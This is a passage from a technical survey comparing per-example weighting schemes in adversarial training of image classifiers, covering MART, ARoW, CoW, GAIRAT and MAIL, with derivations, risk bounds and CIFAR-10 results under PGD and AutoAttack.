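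| Gate on the KL penalty | Image A (right) | Image B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 0 | +1.17 |
| Soft weight, held constant | +0.08 | +0.82 |
| Soft weight with its own gradient | −0.03 | +0.67 |

For image A, the weight's gradient is large enough to reverse the sign. For image B, it cancels only 0.14 of a pull of 0.82. The soft weight does less harm than the hard gate on image B mainly because its value is 0.7 instead of 1. So a soft weight does optimise the condition, but the effect is modest on a misclassified image.

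The table leaves out boosted cross-entropy, whose derivative with respect to the ship logit on the attacked copy of image B is −1.19, so gradient descent raises that logit. Because the clean and attacked copies pass through the same network, the update probably raises the ship logit on the clean image somewhat too, whichever gate is used.

Dong (2023), in *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend*, argues that aligning the outputs on misclassified examples is unnecessary or even harmful. Altinisik and colleagues had made a similar argument. The objection is stronger against a hard gate, which puts the entire penalty on such examples and has no term that favours the right answer on the clean input.

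### Holding the weight constant

A programmer can keep the soft weight and discard its gradient by using an operation that deep learning libraries usually call stop-gradient or detach. It passes a number forward but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives, so only $(1-p_y)\nabla\mathrm{KL}$ remains, as in the middle row of the table. The weight then works like a hard gate that can take many values. It sets how much penalty each image receives without itself pushing $p_y$ up or down.

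Training steps then no longer follow the gradient of the loss as written. The recorded loss can even rise after a small step, because the step accounts for only one of the two ways the parameters affect the loss.

Stop-gradient matters most when the network could lower the loss by changing the weight in a way that makes its predictions worse. If a method multiplied a loss by $p_y$ to emphasise images the network classifies well, the network could lower the loss by reducing $p_y$, the probability it assigns to the labelled class. The weight $1-p_y$ does not have this flaw, because reducing it always requires raising $p_y$.

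MART backpropagates through the weight. Wang and colleagues describe the probabilities behind it as "jointly learned during the training process", which would not be true of a constant, and the version of their loss in the *Friendly Adversarial Training* repository also backpropagates through it. They do not report a run with stop-gradient, so we can't tell from their results whether the weight helps by redistributing the penalty or by raising $p_y$.

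### Four images in one minibatch

The table shows a minibatch of four images from a ten-class problem. The eight classes not shown share the remaining probability equally. The last column gives the soft weight after every logit is doubled, which makes the network more confident without changing any prediction.

| Image | $p_y$ | Highest wrong class | Hard gate | $1-p_y$ | $1-p_y$, logits doubled |
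|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Hesitantly right | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Narrowly wrong | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The soft weight is higher for the image classified correctly with low confidence (0.70) than for the one narrowly misclassified (0.55). The two correctly classified images together receive 0.75 out of a total weight of 2.28, or about a third. If the aim is to reproduce the indicator in $R_{\text{misc}}$, this is an error, because the indicator gives correctly classified images zero weight.

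Soft weighting may be a benefit for adversarial risk. In the barely correct image, the correct class leads by only 0.05, so an attack will very probably change the prediction, and boundary risk counts correct predictions that an attack changes. The narrowly wrong image is already an error before any attack. The hard gate gives the full stability penalty to the narrowly wrong image and none to the barely correct one, although boosted cross-entropy still applies to both.

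A drawback of MART's soft weight is that its emphasis depends on how confident the network is, which varies with the training recipe. In the last column, doubling the logits lowers the weight of the hesitantly right image to 0.49, below that of the narrowly wrong image. This reverses their order even though the predicted classes are the same. The hard gate does not change, because it depends only on which class comes first.

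*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) indicates the size of the effect. It examines a method that also perturbs the network's parameters during training, to raise the loss on examples the network already fits well. Even at epoch 200, the average true-class probability on training data was only about 0.4. The weight $1-p_y$ then averages 0.6, which is closer to a constant than to a gate, and a value of $\lambda$ tuned for a more confident network would make the penalty too strong. The method itself selects examples with a hard indicator, which is 1 when the loss is below a threshold. This indicator also depends on confidence, so a hard decision is unaffected by rescaling only if it tests the predicted class.

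A weakness of hard gates is that a small change in the model's predictions between training steps can switch the whole penalty on or off. Suppose an epoch later the narrowly wrong image has 0.48 for the true class and 0.47 for its rival. The soft weight falls from 0.55 to 0.52, while the hard gate falls from 1 to 0 and removes the penalty. An image near the boundary may switch back and forth many times. MMA avoids a jump because its two losses agree at the boundary, but the KL penalty is generally not zero there, so gating it causes a jump.

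It is hard to say how much the switching matters in practice. The effect may be small, because each image appears once per epoch and a batch of a hundred or more averages over many switches. But Gui and colleagues found that a small change in a cut-off determined whether training collapsed, though their cut-off was on the loss, in one-step training.

### Mislabelled images

Both rules give heavy weight to images with wrong labels. If a photograph of a ship is labelled "aeroplane" and a good network gives "ship" a probability of 0.95 and "aeroplane" 0.02, the hard gate is 1 and the soft weight is 0.98. Both fall only if the network memorises the wrong label.

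The damage depends on what the weight multiplies. The KL divergence does not use the label, so on this image it trains the network to keep predicting "ship" under attack, as it should. The label enters this term only through the gradient of the soft weight, whose effect on the "aeroplane" logit is proportional to $0.02\times0.98$, or about 0.02. Most of the harm in MART comes from boosted cross-entropy, which pulls the prediction on the attacked copy towards "aeroplane" whether the gate is soft, hard or absent.

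A weight on cross-entropy is riskier, because when an example is mislabelled, it can train the model more strongly to predict the wrong label. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, use such a weight in one version of their method and concede that it may be more vulnerable to label noise than standard adversarial training.

Hard examples can reduce accuracy even when they are correctly labelled. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves this for a support vector machine, a linear classifier, trained adversarially on a mixture of normal and hard examples. As the number of hard examples grows, both clean and robust accuracy on normal test examples steadily fall. Doubling an example's weight in a summed loss has the same effect as adding a copy of it, so the theorem suggests that upweighting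 hard examples in the main loss could also reduce accuracy. It is less relevant to a separate stability penalty.

### Steeper curves and gradual schedules

Between a hard gate and $1-p_y$ lies a whole family of weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, which they describe as a softened form of sample selection:

$$w=\sigma\big(-\gamma\,(m-b)\big),\qquad m=p_y-\max_{k\neq y}p_k$$

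Here $b$ is the cut-off and $\gamma$ the steepness. With $b=0$ and very large $\gamma$, the weight acts as the hard gate on misclassification, and with $\gamma=0$ every image has the same weight. In the minibatch above, $\gamma=10$ gives a weight of 0.38 to the narrowly correct image and 0.62 to the narrowly misclassified one. At $\gamma=100$ the weights are 0.007 and 0.993.

The order is now correct at any steepness, because $m$ changes sign exactly at the decision boundary. A steeper curve in $p_y$ alone would not achieve this, since any weight that decreases with $p_y$ ranks an image at 0.30 above one at 0.45. A hard cut-off at $p_y<1/2$, the condition that Yang and colleagues apply at the attacked input, would not achieve it either, because it would select both images.

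If the gradient flows through the weight, a very steep sigmoid has the same faults as the hard gate. It changes abruptly at the cut-off and has almost no gradient anywhere else. The slope of the sigmoid is $\gamma w(1-w)$, so for an image at a distance of 0.1 from the cut-off, it is 1.97 at $\gamma=10$ but only 0.005 at $\gamma=100$.

Another compromise is to introduce the weights late. Wang, Liu and colleagues hold all weights at 1 during a "burn-in" period, arguing that an undertrained network's margins carry little information and that early mistakes in the weights could accumulate. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images that need fewer PGD steps to fool the network. The paper compares burn-in periods of different lengths in 100-epoch runs on CIFAR-10. Introducing the weights early raised PGD-20 accuracy significantly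 but lowered clean accuracy slightly, while introducing them late made the network slightly more robust without lowering clean accuracy.

MART has no burn-in period and may not need one. A new ten-class network assigns the true class a probability of about 0.1, so nearly every image starts with a weight near 0.9. A hard gate would also be open for about nine in ten images at that stage, so the two rules diverge only as the network learns.

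The size of the attack can also vary smoothly. In *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021), the attack uses a constant multiplier instead of a fixed limit for every image. It produces large perturbations for images that the network classifies confidently and correctly, and almost none for those it gets confidently wrong. This is a continuous version of the rule of attacking correctly classified images and leaving misclassified ones clean. Like that rule, it conflicts with the MART pilot experiment.

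### The missing ablation and its nearest substitutes

Wang and colleagues tested MART without the weight $1-p_y$, but not with the hard gate $\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}$ in its place, and their comparison with MMA does not isolate the gate's effect. Their argument for a soft decision therefore has no direct experimental support in their paper.

In their test on random shares of the training images, robust accuracy rose with the share that received the weighted KL term. In the pilot experiment, a hard gate would have applied the penalty to only the 13% of images that the network misclassified. The test suggests that the hard gate might lose some robustness by covering so few images, even if misclassified images matter more than random ones. The soft weight would then do better because it also penalises correctly classified images, not because it makes the condition easier to optimise.

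Wang, Liu and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they tried several weighting rules on the KL term of TRADES, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with each rule. One rule, a step function, gives images below a margin cut-off a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.2. Their method rescales the weights in each batch to average 1, so the total weight on the penalty is the same under every rule. In contrast, the total changed when Wang and colleagues removed the weight from MART.

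| Weight on the KL term | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step function | 81.11 | 53.53 | 50.30 |
| Sigmoid | 81.84 | 53.68 | 50.60 |
| Hinge | 80.17 | 52.23 | 43.40 |

The sigmoid beat the step function by 0.7 points in clean accuracy and 0.3 points under AutoAttack. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.2, so the clean gain looks real and the robust gain is marginal. The step function is a mild version of a hard gate because it never switches the penalty off. Its cut-off on the margin also does not necessarily separate correctly classified examples from misclassified ones.

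The hinge is zero below the cut-off and rises linearly above it. Wang, Liu and colleagues blame its poor AutoAttack result on the images it drops. By their definition, though, those images have the smallest margins, and the method is meant to emphasise them. The failure may come from dropping the wrong images rather than from dropping images at all.

An experiment with GAIRAT's weight inside MART also gives indirect evidence. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* replaces $1-p_y$ on the KL term with the weight based on PGD steps and reports little effect on the result. A step count takes only a few values and has no gradient, so if MART gained much from the smoothness of $1-p_y$ or from the gradient through it, the swap should have made the result worse. However, the two weights also rank images differently, and the effect of that change could have offset the effect of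 losing the smoothness and the gradient.

Two ablations of related methods also showed small effects. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplies the clean cross-entropy by $1-p_y$, and removing this factor slightly lowered clean accuracy. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) fine-tunes a trained network on additional data with a KL penalty, with and without weights on the examples. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy was 54.73% without the weights and 54.69% with them after one epoch, and 56.55% and 56.99% after five. These weights favour easier examples, the opposite of MART's, yet still gave a small gain after five epochs. This weakens the case that the benefit of weighting comes from emphasizing misclassified images.

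A proper test would train MART with the hard gate, with the soft weight held constant and with the original soft weight, tuning $\lambda$ separately for each. It would also evaluate each version with AutoAttack, because Wang and colleagues measured the benefit of the soft weight only with PGD-20, and the ranking of methods can depend on the attack. In *MAIR*, a software library for adversarial training, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) list a ResNet-18 trained with MART at 54.73% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 47.51% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.47% and 49.45% for TRADES.

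## Weighting by the probability on the attacked input

ARoW (Anti-Robust Weighted Regularization), by Yang and colleagues, computes its weight on the attacked input, whereas MART uses the clean input. Yang and colleagues derive the weight from an upper bound on adversarial risk. Like TRADES, ARoW adds a KL penalty to a loss on the clean image, but it varies the strength of the penalty from image to image.

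### The bound and its proof

For each input $x$, let $z$ be a point of the ball where the prediction differs from $h(x)$. If no such point exists, $z$ can be any point of the ball. The bound is

$$R_{\text{adv}}\le\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}+\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq h(z)\}\cdot\mathbf{1}\{p_y(z)<\tfrac12\}\Big]$$

Adversarial risk is natural risk plus boundary risk. The first term on the right is the natural risk, so the second term only has to be at least the boundary risk. An example counts towards boundary risk when $h(x)=y$ and some point of the ball gets a different prediction. The prediction at $z$ then differs from $y$, so some other class is at least as probable there as the correct one. Apart from exact ties, this means $p_y(z)<1/2$. Both indicators are therefore 1 for every such example, which proves the bound.

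TRADES uses the same bound without the gate $\mathbf{1}\{p_y(z)<1/2\}$. The gate removes only changes of prediction that end with the correct class at a probability of at least 1/2, and these can only start from a misclassified image. With two classes, that covers every change that boundary risk ignores, so the gated bound is an equality. With ten classes, a ship whose prediction changes from aeroplane to truck still adds 1 to the gated bound, although boundary risk ignores it.

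### The ARoW loss

Training replaces each of the three indicators with a differentiable function, evaluated at the point $\hat{x}$ that the attack finds.

| Indicator | Replacement |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}$ | Label-smoothed cross-entropy on the clean input |
| $\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq h(z)\}$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x}))$ |
| $\mathbf{1}\{p_y(z)<1/2\}$ | $2\,(1-p_y(\hat{x}))$ |

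The last row uses the factor-of-two inequality from the earlier section on $1-p_y$. The loss for one example is then

$$\ell_{\text{LS}}(x,y)+2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)\,\big(1-p_y(\hat{x})\big)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{LS}}$ is cross-entropy with a softened label. On CIFAR-10, the target is usually 0.82 for the correct class and 0.02 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0.

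As in TRADES, PGD finds $\hat{x}$ by gradient ascent on the KL divergence. For CIFAR-100, the code that Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) released uses cross-entropy instead, to keep training stable. The bound allows this because, when the model classifies the original image correctly, any error on the attacked image is also a change of prediction.

The gradient of the weight also gives ARoW a training signal that TRADES lacks, which raises the true-class probability on the attacked image. This signal has the same effect as cross-entropy on the attacked image with a weight of $2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\cdot p_y(\hat{x})$, so it is weak where the network is confidently wrong, because $p_y(\hat{x})$ is near zero there.

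### Where the guarantee breaks

The abstract by Yang and colleagues describes ARoW as "minimizing a newly derived upper bound of the robust risk". Of the three replacements, the weight and the cross-entropy preserve the bound, but the KL divergence does not. The weight $2(1-p_y)$ is never below its gate, and with the softened labels above, the cross-entropy is at least 1.35 on any misclassified image.

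In the example from the MART section, an attack on a correctly classified image swaps probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. The image adds 1 to the boundary risk, but the weighted penalty at $\lambda=1$ is only 0.0008. No fixed $\lambda$ can correct this underestimate in every case, because the divergence can be arbitrarily small when the prediction changes. The loss also underestimates the risk when PGD misses a point that changes the prediction.

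In an earlier version of the work, Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Adaptive Regularization for Adversarial Training*, proved a bound for two classes that avoids the KL problem. Let the labels be $+1$ and $-1$, let $f(x)$ be a score whose sign is the prediction, and let $\phi(t)=\log_2(1+e^{-t})$. If $z$ maximises $\phi(f(x)f(z))$ over the ball, then

$$R_{\text{nat}}+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}R_{\text{bdy}}\le\mathbb{E}\,\phi\big(y f(x)\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)f(z)\big)\big(1-p_y(z)\big)\Big]$$

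When the attack changes the prediction, $f(x)$ and $f(z)$ have opposite signs, so $\phi$ is at least 1. In the example above, $\phi$ is about 1.001. The disadvantage is that $\phi$ is also close to 1 when both scores are near zero and have the same sign, even though the prediction is unchanged. The ten-class experiments in the same paper use the KL divergence.

Even without the KL problem, the theorem would not show that ARoW's weight is better than no weight. For a correctly classified image whose prediction the attack can change, $2(1-p_y(z))$ is between 1 and 2, while the corresponding factor in TRADES is 1, so the soft bound is looser on the images that boundary risk counts. The theorem shows that the weight is compatible with an upper bound, but only experiments can show whether the weight helps.

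### CoW, the opposite of MART's weight

The definition of boundary risk includes the factor $\mathbf{1}\{h(x)=y\}$, so only correctly classified images contribute to it. The natural soft version of this factor is $p_y(x)$, but MART weights its KL term by $1-p_y(x)$. If the KL term is supposed to represent boundary risk, MART puts the most weight on images that cannot contribute to it.

Yang and colleagues built a second method on this observation, Confidence Weighted Regularization (CoW). In the 2022 version, its loss is

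$$\ell_{\text{LS}}(x,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)\,\min\{1,\;p_y(x)+\tau\}$$

where $\tau=0.2$ keeps some penalty on images with a low true-class probability. They also give a practical reason for protecting confident predictions, namely that a successful attack on one does serious damage.

The bound behind CoW replaces the gate $\mathbf{1}\{h(x)=y\}$ with $2p_y(x)$. With two classes, the case in the 2022 proof, this is valid because a correct prediction has $p_y(x)>1/2$. With more classes, it can fail. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first class is correct, and the attacker can change the prediction. The adversarial risk of this example is 1, but the bound gives $2\times0.4=0.8$ when the change of prediction is counted as 1.

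Multiplying by the number of classes $K$ makes the bound hold, since the largest of $K$ probabilities is at least $1/K$. On CIFAR-10 the factor would be 10, which makes the bound very loose for confident predictions. ARoW's factor of 2 is enough for any number of classes, because an error implies $p_y\le1/2$.

The next table compares the weights on three images of ships. Images A and B come from the MART section. The attack changes the model's prediction on image C from "ship" to "aeroplane".

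| Image | $p_y$ clean, attacked | Boundary risk | ARoW, $2(1-p_y(\hat{x}))$ | CoW, $2p_y(x)$ | MART, $1-p_y(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, stays right | 0.90, 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| B: wrong, stays wrong | 0.30, 0.12 | 0 | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| C: right, becomes wrong | 0.60, 0.25 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

Only C counts towards boundary risk, yet no method gives it the largest weight. ARoW gives B the largest weight because its weighting reflects only whether the attacked prediction is wrong. CoW favours A, since its weighting reflects only whether the clean prediction is right. MART also gives B the largest weight, but C's weight is a smaller fraction of that maximum than it is under ARoW or CoW.

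### Comparing ARoW, CoW and MART

The 2022 experiments subtract $\tau=0.2$ from ARoW's weight and set negative values to zero, so any image whose true-class probability under attack is above 0.8 gets zero weight. The published loss omits $\tau$. The table gives averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10. With weight averaging, the final network uses the average of its parameters over the later epochs.

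| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *With weight averaging* | | | |
| TRADES | 85.86 | 56.79 | 54.31 |
| ARoW | 88.59 | 58.18 | 54.82 |
| CoW | 88.20 | 57.33 | 54.63 |
| *Without weight averaging* | | | |
| TRADES | 85.48 | 56.06 | 53.16 |
| MART | 84.69 | 55.67 | 50.95 |
| ARoW | 87.60 | 56.47 | 52.95 |
| CoW | 86.94 | 56.19 | 53.39 |

Yang and colleagues left MART out of the upper half because weight averaging made it worse. In the lower half, CoW beat MART by 0.5 points under PGD-20 and 2.4 points under AutoAttack. With extra unlabelled images, MART led CoW under PGD-20 (64.10% against 63.27%) but trailed it under AutoAttack (59.33% against 60.12%).

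These figures compare whole methods, so they don't show which weight is better. MART also has a different loss on the attacked image, a different attack and no label smoothing. Yang and colleagues gave it a smaller weight decay, the setting that controls how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero, because MART worked poorly with the value they used for the other methods. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), raising TRADES's weight decay by the same amount improved its AutoAttack accuracy by about one point.

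The ResNet-18 comparison is unfair to MART, which was trained with the larger weight decay and reached a clean accuracy of only 74.87%, compared with 85.24% for CoW. But the gap on the larger network also appears in a separate reproduction. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports accuracies under AutoAttack of 49.11% for MART and 51.75% for TRADES with a WideResNet-34-10.

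ARoW and CoW are easier to compare because they differ only in the weight. They weight images A and B in opposite order, yet their AutoAttack accuracies differ by less than half a point in both halves of the table. They were also nearly equal on ResNet-18 (49.66% for ARoW and 49.86% for CoW) and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images (88.54% and 88.50%). So average robustness seems to depend little on whether images like A or images like B get the larger penalty.

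Both methods have clearly higher clean accuracy than TRADES. This may be partly because their weights reduce the total penalty, which should have a similar effect to lowering $\lambda$. Lowering $\lambda$ from 6 to 3 in TRADES raised clean accuracy to 88.45%, about the same as ARoW's, but reduced AutoAttack accuracy to 53.88%. ARoW is therefore about 0.9 points more robust at similar clean accuracy, although TRADES had no label smoothing in this comparison.

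ARoW's lead over TRADES also holds for other attack sizes. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each method at 8/255 and tested both models at five attack sizes. Under AutoAttack, ARoW led by 1.9 points at 4/255, 1.2 points at 8/255 and 0.5 points at 12/255.

The adaptive weight had a much larger effect when labels were scarce. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (2023) compares a related weight, which also depends on a teacher network, with a constant weight of 1. With 500 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the adaptive weight raised AutoAttack accuracy from 43.93% to 50.76% and clean accuracy from 79.09% to 82.93%. Changing the total penalty usually raises one accuracy and lowers the other, so such a change is unlikely to explain a gain in both.

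*Robust Alignment* (2026) uses a hard decision to make the distinction that ARoW's gate suggests. It calls a correctly classified image a boundary sample if its attacked version is misclassified, and defines separate risks for boundary samples, other correctly classified images and misclassified images. It still fully perturbs the images that withstand the attack and adds a consistency term for them, whereas ARoW reduces the penalty on such images.

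### Label smoothing and the reliability of the weight

The accuracy of a weight based on $p_y$ depends on the accuracy of $p_y$ itself. Networks trained on ordinary labels tend to be poorly calibrated, so predictions with a probability of 0.9 may not be right 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore smooth the labels to make the probabilities, and hence the weights, more accurate. They tested both methods with and without smoothing.

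| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 85.86 | 56.79 | 54.31 |
| TRADES with label smoothing | 86.83 | 57.75 | 54.76 |
| ARoW without label smoothing | 87.68 | 57.54 | 54.58 |
| ARoW | 88.59 | 58.18 | 54.83 |

Smoothing helped TRADES slightly more than ARoW on all three measures, even though TRADES has no weight to correct, so correcting the weight is probably not the main reason smoothing helps. Yang and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty itself benefits from better probabilities, which would explain why both methods gained. However, the comparison doesn't measure calibration, so the benefit could have another source.

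The table also compares the two methods with label smoothing in both, which isolates the effect of the weight better than a comparison with plain TRADES. The weight adds 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.4 points under PGD-20, but only 0.07 under AutoAttack, which is within the variation between runs. ARoW's robustness gain at $\lambda=6$ therefore comes almost entirely from label smoothing.

The amount of smoothing matters little. On ResNet-18 without the threshold $\tau$, doubling the smoothing from its usual level raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 49.96% to 50.11%. Raising $\tau$ from 0 to 0.3, which exempts more images from the penalty, had a clearer effect. Clean accuracy rose from 84.52% to 85.88%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell to 48.86%.

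Models trained with smoothed labels need careful testing, because *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that this training can defeat most gradient-based attacks without making the network reliably robust. ARoW shows no obvious sign of this problem. Its accuracy was 57.78% under APGD-CE, 54.83% under APGD-DLR, 55.69% under FAB and 62.31% under Square Attack, which was the weakest of the four attacks and the only one that doesn't use gradients.

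ARoW smooths every label equally, although its weight depends most on the probabilities of vulnerable images. The method in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead sorts the training images into equal groups by how easily an attack succeeds and gives each group its own amount of smoothing. It is meant to improve calibration, but the same idea could make ARoW's weights more accurate.

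### Which images and classes benefit

ARoW should help vulnerable images most. To check this, Yang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR-10 test images by the true-class probability that a network with standard adversarial training gave them under attack. In each group, they counted the images on which TRADES was robust and the images on which ARoW was robust.

| True-class probability under attack | TRADES | ARoW | Gain | Relative gain |
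|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 317 | 357 | 40 | 12.6% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 945 | 1,008 | 63 | 6.7% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 969 | 1,027 | 58 | 6.0% |
| Above 0.7 | 3,524 | 3,529 | 5 | 0.1% |

The relative gain is largest in the most vulnerable group, as intended, but 121 of the 166 additional robust images come from the two middle groups. Few of the most vulnerable images become robust under either method, so weighting them heavily adds few robust images. Part of the gain may come from label smoothing, which standard TRADES doesn't use.

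Some classes contain many more vulnerable images than others, which *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* treats as a serious problem for adversarial training in general. On CIFAR-10, cats are the hardest class. The next table compares average accuracy with worst-class accuracy.

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | PGD-10, average | PGD-10, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
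| TRADES, $\lambda=4$ | 87.73 | 70.70 | 57.17 | 26.40 |
| TRADES, $\lambda=6$ | 85.69 | 67.10 | 57.38 | 27.10 |
| TRADES, $\lambda=8$ | 84.94 | 65.90 | 58.01 | 27.30 |
| ARoW | 88.58 | 75.10 | 59.23 | 30.80 |
| CoW | 88.41 | 72.20 | 58.34 | 26.40 |

The choice between ARoW and CoW matters more for worst-class robustness than for average robustness. CoW gives the larger penalty to confident images, and its worst-class accuracy under attack is no better than TRADES's at $\lambda=4$, while ARoW's is 4.4 points higher. Since both methods use label smoothing, this is good evidence that ARoW's weight directs robustness towards the harder classes, although the test used only PGD-10.

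Yang and colleagues highlight a larger improvement for cats, from 65.9% to 75.1% on clean images and from 26.1% to 30.2% under PGD-20. Their TRADES figures match the run with $\lambda=8$, which has the lowest clean accuracy of the three. The worst class gains 9.2 points on clean images over that run, but 4.4 points over TRADES at $\lambda=4$, whose average clean accuracy is close to ARoW's.

The benefit also doesn't extend to every class. Under PGD-20, accuracy rose by 7.8 points for ships, 4.7 for deer and 4.6 for birds, but fell by 4.2 for frogs and 1.4 for dogs. The weight therefore doesn't help every hard class, since dogs have only 48.6% robust accuracy under TRADES.

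### The case for MART's weight

Wang and colleagues added MART's weighted KL term as a regulariser, based on their pilot experiment, and not as a surrogate for boundary risk, which is how the objection from boundary risk treats it. MART's boosted cross-entropy on the attacked image already covers the correctly classified images that an attacker can make the model misclassify. A term can improve robustness on test images without being part of the adversarial risk on training images, so a bound on that risk cannot show that $1-p_y(x)$ is the wrong weight.

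MART's experimental support is limited, since the pilot used PGD-20 and a small network, but CoW's success doesn't refute MART's findings. CoW adds its penalty to a cross-entropy on clean images, so the KL term has to supply nearly all the robustness, including on images that are classified correctly but can be flipped by an attack. In MART, the boosted cross-entropy supplies much of that robustness, so the KL term can be concentrated on other images. The best weight may therefore depend on the rest of the loss. Testing $p_y(x)$, $1-p_y(x)$ and $1-p_y(\hat{x})$ in both the MART and TRADES losses, with $\lambda$ tuned for each, would show whether it does.

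## Weights based on distance to the decision boundary, and tests with stronger attacks

MART and ARoW take their weights from the true-class probability. GAIRAT and MAIL instead estimate how close each training image is to the decision boundary and give the most weight to images near it or already on the wrong side. The basic versions of GAIRAT and MAIL beat standard adversarial training by several points under PGD but fell below it under AutoAttack.

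### GAIRAT: counting the steps an attack needs

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* justifies its weights by the network's limited capacity. A ResNet-18 can fit every clean training image, but after 100 epochs of adversarial training it still misclassifies some of the attacked images. If capacity is scarce, training should use it on images near the boundary, where a small shift of the boundary determines whether an attack succeeds.

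The paper also attributes robust overfitting to easy images. During standard adversarial training, the number of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack jumps when the learning rate first drops. From then on, these images dominate each batch, and training on them mostly reinforces what the network already does.

According to the paper, training on worst-case inputs leads the network to avoid large losses, so the size of the loss becomes a poor guide to an image's importance. A second weight is therefore useful even though cross-entropy already puts more weight on hard examples.

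GAIRAT measures closeness while PGD runs. Before each of the $K=10$ steps, the program checks whether the prediction is still right, and $\kappa$ is the number of checks the image passes. An image that the network misclassifies without any attack has $\kappa=0$, and one that resists throughout has $\kappa=10$. The weight is

$$w=\tfrac12\Big[1+\tanh\Big(\lambda+5\Big(1-\frac{2\kappa}{K}\Big)\Big)\Big]$$

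The program rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the batch, then multiplies each image's cross-entropy at the attacked input by its weight. The main experiments use $\lambda=0$ or $-1$. As $\lambda$ grows, all the weights approach 1 and GAIRAT becomes standard adversarial training.

In the paper's experiments, the tanh version did better under PGD than a sigmoid of the same quantity. Since $\tfrac12(1+\tanh a)=\sigma(2a)$, the tanh version is itself a sigmoid, but twice as steep.

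### MAIL: using the probability margin

Wang, Liu and colleagues designed MAIL to replace the step count $\kappa$ because $\kappa$ takes only a few values and depends on the path of the attack. In one example, 50 steps of PGD never changed the prediction, because the loss stopped rising after about 14 steps. A version of PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size fooled the network in about 14 steps, so the same image could count as very safe or quite vulnerable, depending on the attack.

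The largest value of $\kappa$ is also ambiguous. GAIRAT makes its final check before the tenth step, so an image that the model first misclassifies after that step gets the same count as one that it still classifies correctly.

MAIL uses the difference between two probabilities instead:

$$w=\sigma\big(-\gamma(m-b)\big),\qquad m=p_y(\hat{x})-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\hat{x})$$

Wang, Liu and colleagues tried computing the margin on clean and on attacked inputs and chose the attacked version, which did slightly better. MAIL-AT applies the weight to the whole cross-entropy, with slope $\gamma=10$ and $b=-0.5$. MAIL-TRADES applies it only to the KL term, with a gentler slope of $\gamma=2$ and $b=0$.

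The next table applies both formulas to the three ship images from the previous section. Image A is easy, since the network still gives it a probability of 0.60 for "ship" and 0.32 for "aeroplane" after the attack. For image C, which is of medium difficulty, suppose the attack first fools the network after five steps and the final probabilities are 0.25 for "ship" and 0.55 for "aeroplane". The network misclassifies image B even before the attack, and its final probabilities are 0.12 and 0.72. GAIRAT uses $\lambda=0$, and the numbers in brackets are the weights rescaled to average 1 over the three images.

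| Image | $\kappa$ | $m$ | GAIRAT | MAIL-AT | MAIL-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: easy | 10 | 0.28 | 0.00005 (0.0001) | 0.0004 (0.001) | 0.36 (0.61) |
| C: middling | 5 | −0.30 | 0.50 (1.00) | 0.12 (0.42) | 0.65 (1.09) |
| B: misclassified | 0 | −0.60 | 1.00 (2.00) | 0.73 (2.58) | 0.77 (1.30) |

GAIRAT gives image B about 22,000 times the weight of image A, and MAIL-AT gives it about 1,800 times the weight, so image A contributes almost nothing to training under either method. MART's weights for the two images differ only by a factor of seven and multiply only the KL penalty, so image A still contributes its full boosted cross-entropy.

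### From PGD to AutoAttack

GAIRAT's first results looked very good. With a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, it raised the best PGD-20 accuracy from 51.96% to 57.81% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 points. Under a stronger PGD attack, with 40 steps from each of five random starting points, it was still 4.3 points ahead of standard training.

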